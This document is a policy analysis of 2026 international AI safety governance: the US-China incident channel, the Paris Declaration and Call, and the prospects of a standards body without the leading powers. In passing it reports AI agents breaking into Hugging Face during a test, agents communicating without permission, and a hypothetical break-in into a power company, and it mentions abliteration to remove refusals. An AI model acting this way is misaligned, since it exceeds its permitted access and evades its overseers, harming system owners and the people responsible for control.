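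The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which 170 countries attended in Geneva in July, offers a less formal route. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggest that the UN assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including ISO standards and the G7's code of conduct. Countries could then choose what to put into law, so the baseline would help those that have no rules yet but would not bind any that prefer to have none.

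### The US-China incident channel

When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology.

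Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, after which each government published a short statement that they would set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both statements. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, describe the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

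Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a military attack and prepare to retaliate. American officials could quickly call them to explain that it was an accident. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

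Washington could make the call only if somebody there knew about the accident. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the channel would have been useless until then. The company would then have had to tell its own government quickly, and the government would have had to judge the incident serious enough to report. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a state that had launched a real attack could use the same excuse.

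A standards body could help with all of this except the last problem. It could define an incident, set levels of severity and give companies a deadline for reporting. The think tank's July study recommends about 72 hours, which would be too slow for a power cut but reasonable for a stolen model. The two governments could adopt the same definitions without joining the body or letting its inspectors in.

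The agreement has not ended their rivalry, and the American chip rule on overseas data centres followed within two months. The dialogue will survive such measures only if both governments see a practical use for it.

### The Paris Declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a longer text than the Call, and companies were among those that signed the new text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the Dutch government's version. It contains three sets of commitments, and the wording is much firmer in some places than in others.

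The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They single out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

They mention the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, and don't propose a new institution for this work. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten founding members included the United States, the UK and the EU but not China. The institutes have run joint tests on the same models to see how much small differences in method change the results. A certificate would depend on tests like these, because a pass in one country has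 to mean the same as a pass in another. But the network has no power to certify a model or enter a laboratory.

The second set of commitments concerns responsibility. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has no effect where no such standard exists. Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

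Frontier developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test a model before release could therefore argue that it is keeping this commitment. The Call, which no company signed, is much firmer on independent evaluation.

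The Paris text is stronger on what happens inside a laboratory, because developers commit to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This would cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the Call's request for tests before release might have missed. But the commitment would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI could already have stopped its tests and did not. The signatories don't say when a developer must shut down a model or who decides.

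The shutdown promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. The developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They agree that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open release, but they don't agree to test for it or to withhold a model that fails. Mistral and Hugging Face both signed, and would probably have objected to anything stricter.

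The third set covers warnings. The signatories commit to sharing information, but they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" rather than to create a new system for it. Governments commit more concretely to offering confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation. In May, one team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without permission, so such a channel might give a regulator weeks of extra warning.

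The text does not make these promises legally binding. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits. But earlier voluntary promises have had some effect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish policies on severe risks, and a dozen had such policies by 2025. Some of those companies might have published their policies without being asked, and a published policy can still be weak.

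### Who signed in Paris

The first list had six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the Dutch government's list also had the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

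In the Canadian version, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. This makes little practical difference because none of the commitments that follow specifies who would verify what.

Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list for the Call had signed the Paris text by 10 November. Germany, Singapore, Australia and Spain were among those that had not. They may have needed more time, since both texts remained open to new signatures. The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris text but had not signed the Call in September. They may have preferred the Paris text because it proposes no new international institution, though the British government has not opposed one.

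OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important company signatories because they make many of the leading hosted models. Microsoft also signed, but Google, Meta and China's developers did not. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

### Which risks draw agreement

The table compares the Call and the Paris text by risk. "General" means a commitment covers frontier models as a whole without naming that risk.

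| Risk | Testing | Incident reporting | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Call: general; Paris: named | Call: general; Paris: named | Call: a possible new institution | Paris: national authorities |
| Cyberattacks | Call: general; Paris: named | Call: general; Paris: named | Call: a possible new institution | Paris: national authorities |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Call: general; Paris: named | Both: general | Call: a possible new institution | Paris: national authorities |
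| Open-weight models stripped of safeguards | Paris: risk acknowledged, no specific test | Both: general | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Military AI, the race and concentration of power | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Governments and companies agree most widely on testing and reporting. A government can support both without giving up a weapon, slowing its companies down or letting in foreign inspectors. Support is weaker for verification and weakest for enforcement, which the signatories leave entirely to national authorities.

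Governments also share an interest in preventing the risks at the top of the table, since none wants terrorists to have biological weapons or its own companies' AI agents to get out of control. States disagree much more about military AI and about who should lead the industry, because some hope to gain from both. The Call's signatories say that countries must use AI in line with international law and that they don't want to widen the gap in access to its benefits, but they attach no test or reporting duty to either statement.

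Bengio and Altman both list concentration of power among their main dangers, but neither of the agreed texts limits it or how fast companies may develop AI. Governments could have included a maximum speed or a rule on sharing models with outsiders, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to accept it before signing, and the governments that did sign have few leading companies to slow down. The absence of these limits is therefore not surprising, although it leaves control of the race to develop AI entirely to the developers and their home governments.

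### Whether a body could matter without the two leading powers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If the countries that signed in Paris formed a standards body, almost none of these companies would have their headquarters in a member country. The main exception would be Google DeepMind, in London.

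The EU, the UK, Japan and Canada together produce about a quarter of the world's economic output. If they made a safety certificate a condition of sale, as Trager and colleagues suggest, a company that refused to be tested would lose a lot of business. Google's launch of its chatbot Bard gives some idea of how a company might respond. Google released Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but held it back from the EU, where the Irish data protection authority wanted more information. It released Bard there in July, after making some changes. So a rule in one large market can change a product, though it can also delay the product's release there.

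The members would also have some influence over the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. The members could in principle refuse to supply a country that allowed dangerous AI development, but they would be very unlikely to do this to the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and most of the countries involved depend on American military protection.

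The United States could retaliate against much milder measures. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If the body denied a certificate to an American company and granted one to a French company, its decision would be an obvious target. Retaliation would be less likely if OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the tests and asked for the certificate themselves, but the body would then be suspected of industry influence, as the companies' own plan is.

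The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that an agreement can work without the great powers, but also that it can be fragile. Canada and Norway led the effort, and more than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Legal trade in the mines almost ended, and even some countries outside the treaty stopped using them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia, including Finland, decided to leave because they felt threatened and wanted the mines for their own defence. Members of an AI standard could come under similar pressure to leave if it slowed down their companies while American or Chinese companies pulled further ahead.

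Tests and incident reports would be easier to sustain, because they help the countries that carry them out. A British or Japanese institute can download a Chinese open-weight model, measure how well it hacks and warn its own electricity companies without China's approval. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer gives it access. A body without the United States would therefore depend on voluntary access to those models, of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris in the declaration's weakest terms.

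A body without China would have even less influence over open-weight releases, but Chinese companies may be more willing to take part than their absence from Paris suggests. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 alongside Google and Meta, without the US or Chinese government having to join a new institution.
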